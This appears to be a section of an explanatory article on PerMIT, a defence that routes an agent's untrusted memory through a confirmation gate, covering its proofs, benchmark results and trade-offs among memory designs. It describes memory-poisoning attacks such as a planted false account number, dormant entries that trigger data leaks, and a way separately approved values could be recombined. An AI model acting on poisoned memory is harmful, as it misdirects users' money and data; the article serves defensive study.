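### What PerMIT proves

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) takes a stricter approach and divides the work between two models. A reader model can search the untrusted memory but has no tools. A protected agent plans the work and uses the tools, but it receives untrusted entries only as sealed references. To read an entry or use it in a sensitive action, the agent has to send it through a confirmation gate. The gate displays the entry's exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects the entry.

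Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. One is action integrity, which means that a value reaches a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone approved it at that tool's gate. If a supplier's email puts a false account number into memory, the agent can't pay that account until someone approves the number.

The second property, reasoning integrity, concerns hidden influence. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that start in the same way and receive the same user input but have different untrusted memories. Let $\mathrm{DT}$ be everything the gate displays, including the decisions, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

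$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

Untrusted memory can therefore change the agent's behaviour only through something that appears at the gate.

Both proofs assume that the system labels sources correctly, that stored entries can't change and that the gate displays them accurately. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the core of the single-user version. The check rules out certain errors in the reasoning but doesn't show that a company's installation follows the design.

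The proofs also don't guarantee that an approved value is true. If Maria approves a thief's account number, PerMIT treats it as trusted. Her approval doesn't expire, and it covers one value for one tool, whatever the task or the other values in the call. If she approves a payment of €40 to one account and €4,200 to another, action integrity alone would allow €4,200 to go to the first account, because she approved each value separately. The company would also need a check on the whole payment, such as the one in CommitGate.

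Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a dormant memory later triggers an attempt to leak private data. When a language model made the gate's decisions, no attack succeeded on any of the four agent models. The published success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty attempts per setting, so the test could easily have missed a true success rate of a few per cent.

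Protection reduced usefulness in some cases. With GPT-5.4, an undefended memory system scored 99% on a combined measure of useful abilities, and 20% of attacks succeeded. PerMIT scored 79% when GPT-5.4 checked its own requests. LLM-Auditor, an existing defence, scored 91% with the same model and also stopped every attack, but it let some through with GLM-5. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who adapt their text to the model that checks requests, or measured how much work the approvals would create for people.

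PerMIT also lets agents share memory. Once enough different users have approved an entry, ten in the main experiment, it becomes available to everyone without a new check. Communities of up to 90 agents used this method to build a store of advice on telephone customer support, and none of 12 planted instructions received enough approvals to be shared. Disposable agents can still benefit from this shared experience. When new agents with no history of their own used the advice on unfamiliar problems, their average score rose by 14 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with Kimi K2.5, but hardly at all with GLM-5, which already did well.

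### Three designs for three tasks

The table compares a full reset, curated memory held by a separate service, and a persistent machine.

| Task | Full reset | Curated memory | Persistent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off document summary | Loses nothing useful | Adds little | Leaves copies of the document behind |
| Week-long software project | Repeats set-up and failed attempts | Keeps decisions and test results | Saves the most set-up time, but an intrusion can last all week |
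| Personal assistant | Makes users repeat their preferences | Keeps selected facts that users can inspect | Puts memories, files and logins in one place |

A full reset is best for summarizing a document. The instance needs only the document and the desired length, and keeping either in memory afterwards helps nobody.

For the software project, curated memory is a sensible default. Each session can start from a clean snapshot and receive the current code, the test results and a short list of decisions. If rebuilding the environment takes an hour, a persistent machine may be worth the extra risk, but the company should use it only for that project, keep the credentials for publishing software elsewhere, and delete the machine at the end of the week.

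The case for memory is strongest for a personal assistant, because much of its value comes from knowing the user's habits and commitments. It also reads messages from strangers and may be able to spend money, so a false memory can do serious harm. Curated memory suits it better than a machine that keeps everything, provided users can see and delete what it stores. The assistant can remember a preference for aisle seats for years, but it should get the user's approval before paying rent into a new bank account for the landlord.
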